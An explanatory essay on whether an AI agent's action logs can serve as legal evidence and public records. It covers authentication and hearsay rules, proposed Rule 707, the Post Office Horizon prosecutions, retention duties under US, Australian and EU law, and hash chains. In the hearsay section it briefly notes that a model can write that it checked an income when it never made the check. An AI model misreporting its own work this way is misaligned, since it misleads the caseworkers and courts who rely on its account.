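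These numbers are weak evidence about the city's chances. The 19 opinions are not a random sample of all uses of the rule, because judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody disputes, and the essay acknowledges that it misses such cases. Even in a random sample of 19, 12 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 40 to 80 per cent. None of the opinions concerned an AI agent's log. Only one involved AI, in a New York prosecution with spreadsheets of encrypted messages that AI had allegedly decrypted and organised.

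Even this small sample shows that courts disagree about how much 901(b)(9) requires. A federal court in Mississippi held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. But a federal appeals court accepted a witness's testimony about tracking missing mail with an Apple AirTag as enough, although she was not familiar with the device's internal operations. The sample also shows that there is usually another way to authenticate the evidence, since 13 of the 19 opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge. The city would be wise to bring both the engineer and some evidence that the tracing software records calls correctly.

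### Certificates in place of witnesses

The engineer may not have to appear. Rule 902 lists items that need no outside witness to authenticate them, and three of its paragraphs suit a log:

- Under 902(11), the custodian of a business record, or another qualified person, certifies that it meets the conditions of the business-records exception to the hearsay rule.
- Under 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic process or system generated the record and that it produces an accurate result.
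- Under 902(14), a qualified person certifies that data copied from a device or file matches the original. The usual method is to compare hashes.

The city would have to give the applicant advance notice and a chance to inspect both the record and the certificate. A challenge usually has to begin with that inspection, because an applicant who has only a printout has little to show an expert.

Each certificate covers less than its wording may suggest. If the vendor exports the log for the lawsuit and compares hashes under 902(14), the match proves that the court's copy is the same as the file on the server that day, but not that the file was unaltered in the months before, when someone could have edited it. The vendor also can't certify the state agency's database or the model provider's logs, so the city may need a separate certificate from each company or office whose data it uses. A certificate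 under 902(13) covers only authenticity. As Furman points out, the official note to that rule leaves the other side free to object that the information is unreliable.

### Hearsay, and why machine output usually escapes it

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the opponent can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so output that a machine produces by itself is usually not hearsay.

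In the much-cited case *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico, and prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a digital tack at the coordinates of the arrest. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the tack was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The court said that the authentication rules address concerns about malfunction, and that the party offering such an image would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy.

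An agent's log contains both kinds of material, and a lawyer would have to go through it item by item.

| Item in the log | Where it came from | Likely position under the hearsay rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time, tool name and "success" code | Vendor's software | Not hearsay |
| Instruction to apply the income rule | Vendor's staff | Not hearsay, since an instruction asserts nothing |
| Text of the application | Applicant | Not hearsay if the city offers it against the applicant |
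| Income figure | People who reported or typed it, through two computer systems | Hearsay if it is offered to prove the household's income, but not to prove what the agent received |
| Approval click | Caseworker | Probably not hearsay, since the click is itself the approval |
| "Income exceeds the limit" | Model | Probably not hearsay, though it would be if a caseworker had written it |

The income figure matters most in the grant case. It began as a person's statement, so it isn't machine output, even though two computers passed it on. The city can use it without a hearsay problem to prove only that the agent received 58,000 and applied the rule to it, because that doesn't depend on whether the figure is true. To prove that the household earned 58,000, the city needs a hearsay exception.

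The obvious hearsay exception is Rule 803(6), which covers business records. Rule 803(8) is a similar exception for the records of public offices. Under 803(6), the record must have been made at or near the time of the event, by someone with knowledge or from information they supplied. An organisation must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness, or a certificate under Rule 902(11), must show all this. The opponent can still defeat the exception by showing that the source of the information, or the way the record was made, indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

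The exception rests on much the same idea as the archivists' old presumption, that an organisation has reason to keep its working records accurate. By the same reasoning, courts have grounds to distrust records made for a dispute. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement given after a crossing accident by its engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record, because such reports were mainly useful for litigation and not for running a railway. If a vendor's employee wrote an account of the grant run after the applicant sued, the city would face the same objection.

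### Where the agent's own text fits badly

These categories work well for a person's assertions and a machine's measurements, but not for a sentence a model wrote, such as "I checked the income with the state agency and it exceeds the limit." It reads like a caseworker's note, but a model can describe a check it never made. If a caseworker had written the sentence, the city would need a hearsay exception to use it as proof. Because no person wrote it, the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, so the untested claim would be easier to admit than a caseworker's note.

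The text may also contain other people's statements. If the agent's summary includes an employer's emailed confirmation of the salary, that statement is still hearsay when the city offers it to prove the salary, and the model may have changed its meaning. An archived copy of the email would be better evidence than the paraphrase, though the city would still need a hearsay exception to admit it.

Furman thinks the hearsay rule is probably the wrong tool for AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, disagrees. His article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), argues that existing rules are mostly adequate for AI but leave a gap when non-experts repeat its output. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying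 that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

For an agent's log, Bellin's proposal usefully separates the model's claims from the software's entries. A tool call is a request, so the hearsay rule mostly wouldn't cover it, while a claim such as "income exceeds the limit" would need an exception. But the business-records exception depends on someone with knowledge, and it isn't obvious what a model "knows" when it writes a sentence. A court might accept the figure's presence in the model's context as enough, or it might want proof that the model used the figure. For many purposes, the city can avoid the problem by offering the text only to show what the caseworker read before she clicked.

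### Two words that lawyers and archivists use differently

Archivists judge a record's reliability by how the organisation made it. In evidence law, reliability usually means the soundness of the method or system that produced the evidence. An archivist could therefore consider a badly tested agent's log reliable if a strict procedure governed every entry, while a court could reject the agent's conclusions as unreliable. Conversely, a laboratory instrument may be very accurate, but an unlabelled printout from it is a poor record of any particular test.

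The term "authentication" causes more confusion. The archivists' declaration settles that a record is authentic, but in court the other side can still argue that an authenticated item is fake. An archivist who hears that a court has authenticated a log may wrongly think the court has found it genuine.

Rule 901(b)(9) adds to the confusion because it puts a test of accuracy inside a rule about authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the work of Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor who calls the provision "an apple among oranges" and wants it repealed. The other examples in 901(b) are ways to show that a particular item is genuine, whereas 901(b)(9) is a way to show that a system works. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, accepted that the provision was misplaced but was reluctant to drop it because it also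 helps to authenticate readings from simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors.

Whichever rule the city uses to get the log admitted, the jury may still disbelieve it. The applicant can cross-examine the engineer, point to missing entries, and offer the state agency's own query log if it shows a different figure. A court might well admit a log with gaps, like the one from the Canadian operations centre, and leave the jury to weigh the gaps.

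### Proposed Rule 707 and evidence from AI

If an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the party to show that the expert's methods are reliable. If a technician who knows nothing about the system prints out its answer, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. The committee has studied this gap since October 2023. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a draft Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee gave the example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

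The text released for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the standards for expert testimony. It had to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The text exempted simple scientific instruments.

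Furman reports that most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover anything from a phone to a kitchen appliance. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Some people wanted a duty to notify the other side. Others wanted the rule to have its own standards, separate from Rule 702, or disagreed about whether a party should always have to bring an expert.

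Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that the rule would probably backfire by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert, and Roth answered that the existing rules already allow this. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* agrees with her that a rule is needed, because AI output often works like expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny.

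People also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right. The witness looked only for generative AI, but the problem also includes older tools such as facial recognition. Evidence that nobody challenges may also never appear in a published opinion.

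The committee's May 2026 redraft of the rule replaces "machine-generated evidence" with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence", sets out the four standards in its own text and adds a duty to give notice. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

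The draft note accompanying the rule is the most useful part for people who design logs. Under the note, courts should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also consider whether outsiders have tested the system and whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually find that the party offering it has not shown that the method is reliable, though training details and validation studies may be enough to show this.

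After rewriting the rule, the committee decided to consult technologists and lawyers before any further round of comment. It met them in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, where an OpenAI lawyer said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Rule 707 is still a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Even if the committee revives the rule, it can't take effect before December 2029.

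The deepfake panel concerned another draft, Rule 901(c), which would apply if the applicant claimed that someone had used generative AI to fabricate the log. The applicant would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The city would then have to persuade the judge that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. According to Brinsa, Capra's proposed list of facts that could support such a challenge includes inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata, gaps in custody and the absence of the original file. An agent's log is text, which is easy to fake, so these details deserve care even without the rule. The committee hasn't adopted the draft, partly because courts have seen few disputes about deepfakes. In a survey with 931 responses, 15 federal judges reported one.

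### Would Rule 707 cover a log of actions?

Most of the grant log would fall outside the rule, which applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. Someone who had watched the agent query the tax database at 14:02 could testify to that as an ordinary witness, with no need for expertise. The log entries are also hardly a product of AI, because the vendor's ordinary software writes them, though they would be if the vendor let the agent write its own log.

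It is less clear whether the draft applies to the agent's conclusion. The draft's definition of AI includes systems that make decisions, so it clearly covers an agent that rejects applications. But if the city offers the rejection only to show what the decision was, nobody is using it as an opinion. If the city offers it to prove that the household was ineligible, whether the draft applies depends on how much expertise the conclusion requires. Comparing an income with a limit requires none. If the agent had estimated the cost of repairs from photographs, a human witness would probably need to be an expert to do the same, and the city would have to show that the agent makes such estimates reliably.

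So the hearsay rule does not cover the entries for tool calls, because no person made them, and Rule 707 does not cover them, because they are not opinions. They face little more than the low standard of Rule 901. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* warns of this gap for ordinary electronic data that a non-expert presents, and cites it as a reason to keep 901(b)(9) for now. Rule 901(b)(9) may be in the wrong place, but for a log of actions it could be the only rule that makes anybody address whether the logging software was accurate. Even then, the city could authenticate the log with a witness instead.

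### England's presumption and the Post Office cases

In the United States, a party that offers computer evidence must usually produce something to support it, although a judge can accept the accuracy of a familiar process without proof. English courts instead presume that a computer was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A defendant who says the computer was wrong must therefore find some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove anything about the system.

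The law used to be stricter in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the requirement served little purpose, because most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by someone entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the section, and from 2000 prosecutors could rely on the presumption.

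At about the same time, the Post Office was equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself. Some of the accused went to prison.

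Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in 2010, accused of stealing money that Horizon showed as missing. Her lawyers argued that the system might be at fault and asked the court to halt the case because the Post Office had not disclosed enough about Horizon. The trial went ahead, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Hundreds of sub-postmasters later sued the Post Office together. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on the system as a proven loss and had left the accused to prove otherwise. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute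 in 2024.

The defendants had needed several kinds of record that the other side held:

- The full transaction data for the branch. Fujitsu kept an audit copy, but the Post Office brought many cases without obtaining it, so the accused could not trace a shortfall to a particular transaction.
- Fujitsu's log of known errors. It would have shown that other branches had reported unexplained discrepancies and would have given a defendant the evidence of a fault needed to rebut the presumption.
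- A record of remote changes. Without it, a sub-postmaster could not tell whether someone at Fujitsu had altered the accounts.

The defendants needed information about the system that produced the branch accounts, so a perfect copy of the accounts would not have solved these problems. The presumption gave the Post Office little reason to look for that information.

The applicant in the grant case would need the same things from the city and its vendor: the saved contexts and tool results, reports of faults from other applications, and a list of everyone who had changed the log. Most of these are not in the trace of the run, however detailed it is. A federal court can order the parties to disclose them, but only if they still exist and the applicant's lawyer knows to ask for them.

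The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it in criminal cases. Like the American committee, the ministry found it difficult to decide how much evidence a new rule should cover. Almost every prosecution now involves text messages, photographs or other digital material, and requiring proof that every device worked could slow the courts badly. The ministry therefore looked for a way to separate evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, but an agent's log contains both, sometimes in the same entry.

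## The public-records view: which agent records must be kept, and for how long

Public-records law requires a public body to document certain things, keep the records for a set time and, in most cases, show them to members of the public who ask. These duties apply before anyone knows which decisions people will dispute, which matters because a court can use only the evidence that has survived.

### The duty to document

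The US Federal Records Act requires every federal agency to "make and preserve records" that adequately document its organisation, policies, decisions, procedures and essential transactions. An agency can therefore break the law by failing to record an important decision, even if it never destroys a record.

The Act's definition of a record has two parts. An agency must have made or received the information, and the information must be either preserved by the agency or "appropriate for preservation". Almost everything in an agent run would meet the first part, so most arguments will be about the second.

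The National Archives explains these terms in its memo of 21 August 2026. An agency makes information when its employees create it in their official duties, or when contractors do so on its behalf. The agency preserves information by filing it or keeping it in some other systematic way. Information is appropriate for preservation if the agency ought to keep it, even if no agency policy covers it.

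Suppose a federal agency, not the city, runs the grant programme. The vendor is then a federal contractor, and the agency has plausibly "made" the trace that the vendor's software writes while handling applications. But the agency may not have "received" the model provider's copy until someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system for official use.

### What turns AI material into a record

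According to a National Archives memo, AI material's status as a record depends on whether the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, controlled it, or must keep it for another business or legal reason. The memo gives no formula for weighing these factors and leaves the decision mainly to each agency.

In one of its examples, an employee asks an AI system some early questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's subject and never uses or shares the answers. Those exchanges are probably not records, even though the system logged them. In another, staff use AI to search for documents that a member of the public has requested. The agency may require them to file the prompts with the case, because someone may later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration.

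An agency may destroy a record only under a retention schedule that the National Archives has approved. How long the agency must keep the record usually depends on its content. An email written by AI falls under the schedule for emails, and a final report written by AI falls under the schedule for that kind of report.

A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer useful. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists. The underlying schedule, General Records Schedule 5.2, excludes from both classes any record that the agency needs as evidence of decision-making, an important limit that the memo's summary leaves out.

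Applied to the grant case, the memo gives clear answers for the beginning and end of the run and uncertain ones for the middle.

| Item | Is it a record? | When could the agency destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection letter | Yes | When the schedule for grant files allows |
| Caseworker's approval | Yes, as evidence of the decision | With the grant file |
| Income figure that the agent received | Yes if the agency captures it, and probably even if only the vendor holds it | With the grant file |
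| Agent's standing prompt | Probably, if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official work | Depends on which schedule the agency applies |
| Other contexts and tool results | Unclear | Perhaps once the letter exists, if the agency calls them intermediary |
| Search results that the agent never used | Probably not | At any time |
| Full trace on the vendor's server | Not just because the vendor keeps it | At any time, until it becomes a record |
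| Contract and test results | Yes | Under the general schedules for purchasing and system testing |

The full trace is the hardest item. The memo's audit trail of employees' activity became a record only once investigators used it. If the agency treats the trace the same way, the trace becomes a record when the appeal arrives, eight months after the decision. The vendor might have deleted it by then without breaking any records rule.

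A better reading is that the trace is appropriate for preservation from the first day, because the agency already knows that applicants can appeal and therefore needs the trace for a legal obligation. The search prompts example supports this reading, but an agency that wanted to keep less could cite the audit trail example instead.

### When the agent uses the output itself

The memo lists five common uses of AI in agencies: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, producing transcripts or summaries of meetings, and revising text. In all five, a person prompts the system and decides what to do with the output. The agent in the grant case, however, looks up an income and uses the result in its next step without an employee seeing it first.

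This makes the test of reliance ambiguous. If only people can rely on information, the record of the decision might contain just what the caseworker saw before she clicked. If the agency relies on whatever its agent relies on, the record also includes every tool result that fed into the rejection. The memo does not address the point, but the second reading makes more sense, because otherwise an agency would have fewer records to keep each time it removed a person from the process.

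The tests of circulation and personal convenience are also hard to apply to agents. An employee's private notes are usually not records, because they help only the person who wrote them. An agent has no such private notes, because the text it writes at step 9 may determine what it does at step 10, even if nobody else ever reads it. One could compare that text to an uncirculated draft, which suggests it is not a record, or to a memo from one official to another, which suggests it is.

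Other factors apply well when no person is involved. The agency can ask whether it controls the trace, whether the agent is part of its systems, and whether it will need the information to defend its decisions. These are probably the factors to start with for agents. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses of AI emerge.

### Why an archive would want agencies to keep less

There is a reasonable case for the memo, starting with the volume of exchanges. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, an official put the number of AI users across the federal government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026. If each of them sent ten prompts a day, the government would have 34 million new exchanges to classify every working day. Agents would add many more, since a single grant application produces 40 model calls.

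Storage is fairly cheap, but somebody has to search the records and review them before release. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request federal records, and the offices that answer requests are already far behind. They received 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). At 25 departments and agencies, the staff handling requests shrank by 16 per cent while backlogs grew by 27 per cent. None of this concerned AI records, and part of the problem came from staff cuts the government chose to make. Still, an office in this position would struggle if every request for a policy file also brought in thousands of chatbot exchanges.

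The memo is also consistent with federal rules that have long treated some rough notes and preliminary drafts as non-records if nobody circulated them. Nobody expects an official to save each sentence she deletes, and it would be odd to impose a stricter rule because she tried out the sentence in a chatbot first.

That argument is good for chatbots but weaker for agents. A caseworker who rejects an application by hand writes down little of her thinking, but the person hearing the appeal can ask her what figure she was looking at. With an agent, the saved context is the only good source for that fact, so discarding it loses more than discarding the caseworker's notes would.

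### Decisions that leave no record

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Under the memo, prompts are likely to be records if someone has captured and saved them in an agency system and either circulated them or used them for an official purpose. An agency that never sets up a way to capture prompts therefore has few that qualify.

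A defender of the memo could correctly answer that the Act also covers information appropriate for preservation, and that the duty to make records applies whether or not a system saves anything. But these requirements are hard to enforce, because an outsider who suspects that an agency should have kept something has to show that it existed and mattered, and the agency judges both first.

In 2025 a reporter asked cities in Washington State for their employees' ChatGPT logs, according to *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026) on Coates' Canons, the University of North Carolina's local-government blog. The prompts in one log showed that an employee preparing a call for bids on billing software had asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "exclude" one company "without explicitly saying so", and for others that would favour a competitor. Some of ChatGPT's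 wording appeared in the published call for bids, and the competitor won a contract worth $2.7 million.

The final document alone would have looked like an ordinary list of requirements. A federal agency applying the August memo could easily discard such a prompt as a step towards the final document, or never capture it from the employee's ChatGPT account. The agency ought to keep the prompt as evidence of how it made a purchasing decision, but the employee who wrote it would have little reason to submit it.

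Steve Zansberg argues in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that the public is entitled to know what a chatbot's answer depends on, just as it is entitled to know which people contribute to a policy. That includes the prompt, the data behind the model and the program that processes them. The argument is convincing for prompts, which an agency's own staff write. It is less convincing for training data, which the agency usually neither holds nor controls, and which would explain little about why a particular grant was rejected.

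Agencies have resisted releasing even prompts. The Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld more than 100 documents about how its team used AI to pick out regulations to change or eliminate, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The department cited a FOIA exemption for internal deliberation, which it applied to AI prompts and "deliberative AI input". Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chatbot exchanges on similar grounds. When Zansberg's article appeared in September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether either kind of law covers officials' exchanges with chatbots.

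These refusals are less serious than a failure to keep anything. The housing department had to acknowledge that the documents existed, and a judge can examine them and order their release, which is impossible for contexts that no longer exist. The worry extends beyond the agencies that the August memo covers. In November 2026, *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) reported that two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of the president's use of AI.

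### Other rules start from different defaults

The US Army took nearly the opposite approach a year before the August memo. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) directs those responsible for the Army's AI systems to capture prompts, outputs, repeated attempts and feedback. They then decide which of these are records and must document their criteria and reasoning. Officials must also release prompts requested under FOIA when they qualify as public records.

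Capturing first helps in the grant case because it may become clear that a tool result matters only when somebody appeals, and a wrong classification does less harm if the data still exist. But the memo is not entirely consistent. One paragraph requires staff to retain all user interactions as official records, while the next asks them to identify which ones qualify. A later paragraph tells staff to minimise data collection, but the memo doesn't explain how to do that while capturing everything.

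Australia defines a record more broadly than the United States does and relies on retention rules to reduce the volume. National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that a government agency creates or receives as Commonwealth records. Agencies may still destroy low-value drafts under what Australian law calls normal administrative practice, and they can usually discard prompts to AI office assistants. They might therefore keep about as much material as American agencies do, but they have to justify destroying even material that an American agency could decide was never a record.

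The Australian advice is also much better suited to agents, because it has a separate part on AI inside business systems. Where such a system makes decisions with minimal oversight, agencies need more rigorous records. They should document how the system works in general and how it reached each decision, and they may need to keep prompts, source content and other inputs. The more an agency relies on the system's decisions, the more supporting material it should keep, possibly including test results. If the technology can't supply the necessary evidence, the agency should reconsider whether AI is suitable for the task.

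The last point gives agencies more bargaining power with vendors. If a vendor saves only the names of tool calls, the agency has less to file under the August memo, but under the Australian advice it also has a reason to buy something else. The National Archives of Australia also wants a label on any AI content that is filed without human review, to warn readers that nobody has confirmed it. Such a label could be added to the entry for the agent's statement that the income exceeds the limit with almost no extra work.

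The New Zealand government suggests keeping a representative sample of interactions with the public when a chatbot answers general enquiries. A sample is enough to check whether the chatbot usually gives good answers. But it would not help an applicant whose case was not sampled, so an office that makes decisions about individuals needs a record of every case.

The city in the grant case would follow its state's law. North Carolina's definition of a public record, for example, covers anything an agency makes or receives in connection with public business, whether or not it is worth preserving, according to Coates' Canons. An official makes the prompt and receives the output, so both are public records. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* gives much the same advice and applies it even to personal accounts.

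North Carolina law also addresses records that a supplier holds. The city of Charlotte hired the consulting firm Ernst & Young to survey its council members, and the answers stayed on the firm's servers. Charlotte argued that it did not possess them. In *Gray Media Group v. City of Charlotte* (2023), the state's Court of Appeals ruled that it did, because the contract entitled the city to its data on request during the contract and for three years afterwards.

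The housing office could write a similar clause into its contract with the vendor. Without one, it might be unclear whether the office has any right to the trace. The contract also has to specify a retention period, because the office can't get the trace after the vendor deletes it.

North Carolina's schedules base the retention period on the substance of the record. Once the office has approved a final version, staff may destroy any drafts and working papers that nobody needs any more to back up its reasoning or findings. This is also a good test for the intermediate records of an agent run. The office should keep the income figure, the version of the rule and the context behind the rejection because they all support the conclusion, but it probably doesn't need to keep an early search that retrieved the wrong form.

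### The EU's six months

The EU's AI Act regulates the logs themselves, and it applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Its logging duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. If the housing office were in an EU city, its agent would probably be high-risk, though a home-repair grant might not count as essential.

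Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. It doesn't specify whether the log of an agent that handles grants must include the text of a tool result or the wording that a caseworker approved.

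Article 19 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, which in the grant case would be the vendor. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the housing office. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but changes the EU agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems like this one.

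A six-month minimum is too short for the grant case. If the office and the vendor each kept their logs only that long, both could delete them about two months before the appeal arrived. The 180-day limit for transitory records in the United States would have almost the same effect.

Six months is only the minimum, though. The main requirement is to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. An office that uses an agent to make appealable decisions should keep the logs at least until the deadline for appeals has passed. But Article 12 is mostly about monitoring the system, so a vendor could argue that six months is long enough to notice faults. Article 86 is a reason to keep the logs longer, because it gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and an office without its logs would find it hard to give an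 accurate one.

Under Article 18 of the Act, the provider must keep the system's technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. In the eighth month, the applicant's lawyer might therefore find a thorough description of how the agent was supposed to work but no remaining log of what it did with this application.

### Keeping enough and deleting enough

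A grant application contains a household's income and perhaps details of a disability or a divorce. The agent's program copies that information into many successive contexts, so a full trace may contain dozens of copies. Keeping everything for years would protect applicants who appeal, but it would also risk exposing the private information of the many more who never do.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. Being able to answer an appeal is a legitimate purpose, so the office can justify keeping the relevant parts of a run until the deadline for appeals. Keeping all 40 contexts indefinitely without a specific purpose would be much harder to justify. The AI Act's six-month minimum also does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

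The GDPR's right to erasure poses a limited threat to the record because it has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. If the office no longer needs the trace but the applicant needs it for a claim, the applicant can also ask the office to restrict its use instead of deleting it. However, the applicant has to know that the trace exists and ask before the office deletes it.

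A lawsuit can override routine deletion. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, along with much of the data that business customers sent through the API. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

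Under the order, OpenAI kept millions of people's chats longer than they had expected, because of a dispute in which they had no part. The order would not have helped much with an appeal about a grant. OpenAI held the logs separately for the copyright case, and neither a housing office nor an applicant could simply look something up in them. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements, and there would have been nothing of theirs to preserve. Such an order can stop a company from deleting data it still has, but in the grant case most of the provider's data would be gone before anyone thought of going to court.

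For the grant case, the office needs its own retention schedule. It would be safer to keep the whole run, with tight limits on who can read it, until the deadlines for an appeal and a lawsuit have passed, because the office can't reliably tell which contexts mattered before it knows what the applicant will complain about. An old note in the file may look irrelevant until someone suspects that it influenced the rejection. After the deadlines, the office could reduce the record to the decision, the income figure, the rule and the approval, and keep those for as long as the schedule for grant files requires. Security engineers have ways to delete the remaining text and still prove what it contained. If an applicant complains before the deadline, the office would have to suspend deletion for that case and tell the vendor to do the same.

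## The security engineers' view: a record must show any later change

When an office keeps a log for years, someone could change it at any point in that time. Security engineers want readers to be able to detect such a change without trusting whoever stored the log.

Their best argument is that whoever keeps a record may have a motive to change it. In the grant case, the vendor holds the trace and could lose its contract if the trace shows that the agent misread a figure. The housing office is defending its own decision. The sub-postmasters were worse off because they could not see Fujitsu's remote changes to their accounts. A record that shows any later change also protects honest custodians. Without one, an office that never altered its log cannot prove this to a suspicious applicant, just as nobody could clear the Canadian operations centre of tampering. The archivists' access rules help,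 but the custodian's own administrators usually enforce them, so a reader who relies on them is still trusting the custodian.

### Hash chains

A log keeps growing, so one hash of a finished file is not enough. Engineers instead compute a new hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h(0).

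Suppose the state agency returned the correct income, 38,000, but the agent misread it and rejected the application. An engineer at the vendor later changes the entry to 58,000 to make the rejection look right. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after the edit | Hash recomputed from the edited log |
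|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, tax database returned 38,000 | 7c1e | 14:02, tax database returned 58,000 | b90a |
| 2 | 14:09, caseworker approved rejection | 42d8 | Unchanged | e613 |
| 3 | 14:10, letter sent | a5f7 | Unchanged | 0c2b |

A reader who checks the log starts from h(0) and recomputes each hash. The edited first entry gives b90a, but the log contains 7c1e, so the check fails. If the engineer also replaces 7c1e with b90a, the check fails at entry 2, because 42d8 was computed from 7c1e. To hide the edit, the engineer has to replace all three hashes.

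Unfortunately, this is easy, because the hash function is public and fast. Anyone who can write to the whole log can produce a false version with a perfect chain. The false version ends in 0c2b instead of a5f7, but only someone who kept a5f7 elsewhere would notice. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without entry 3. An auditor who replays the chain therefore also needs an outside copy of the last hash to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* is too optimistic when it claims that an auditor can confirm this by replaying the chain.

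### Signatures, timestamps and publication

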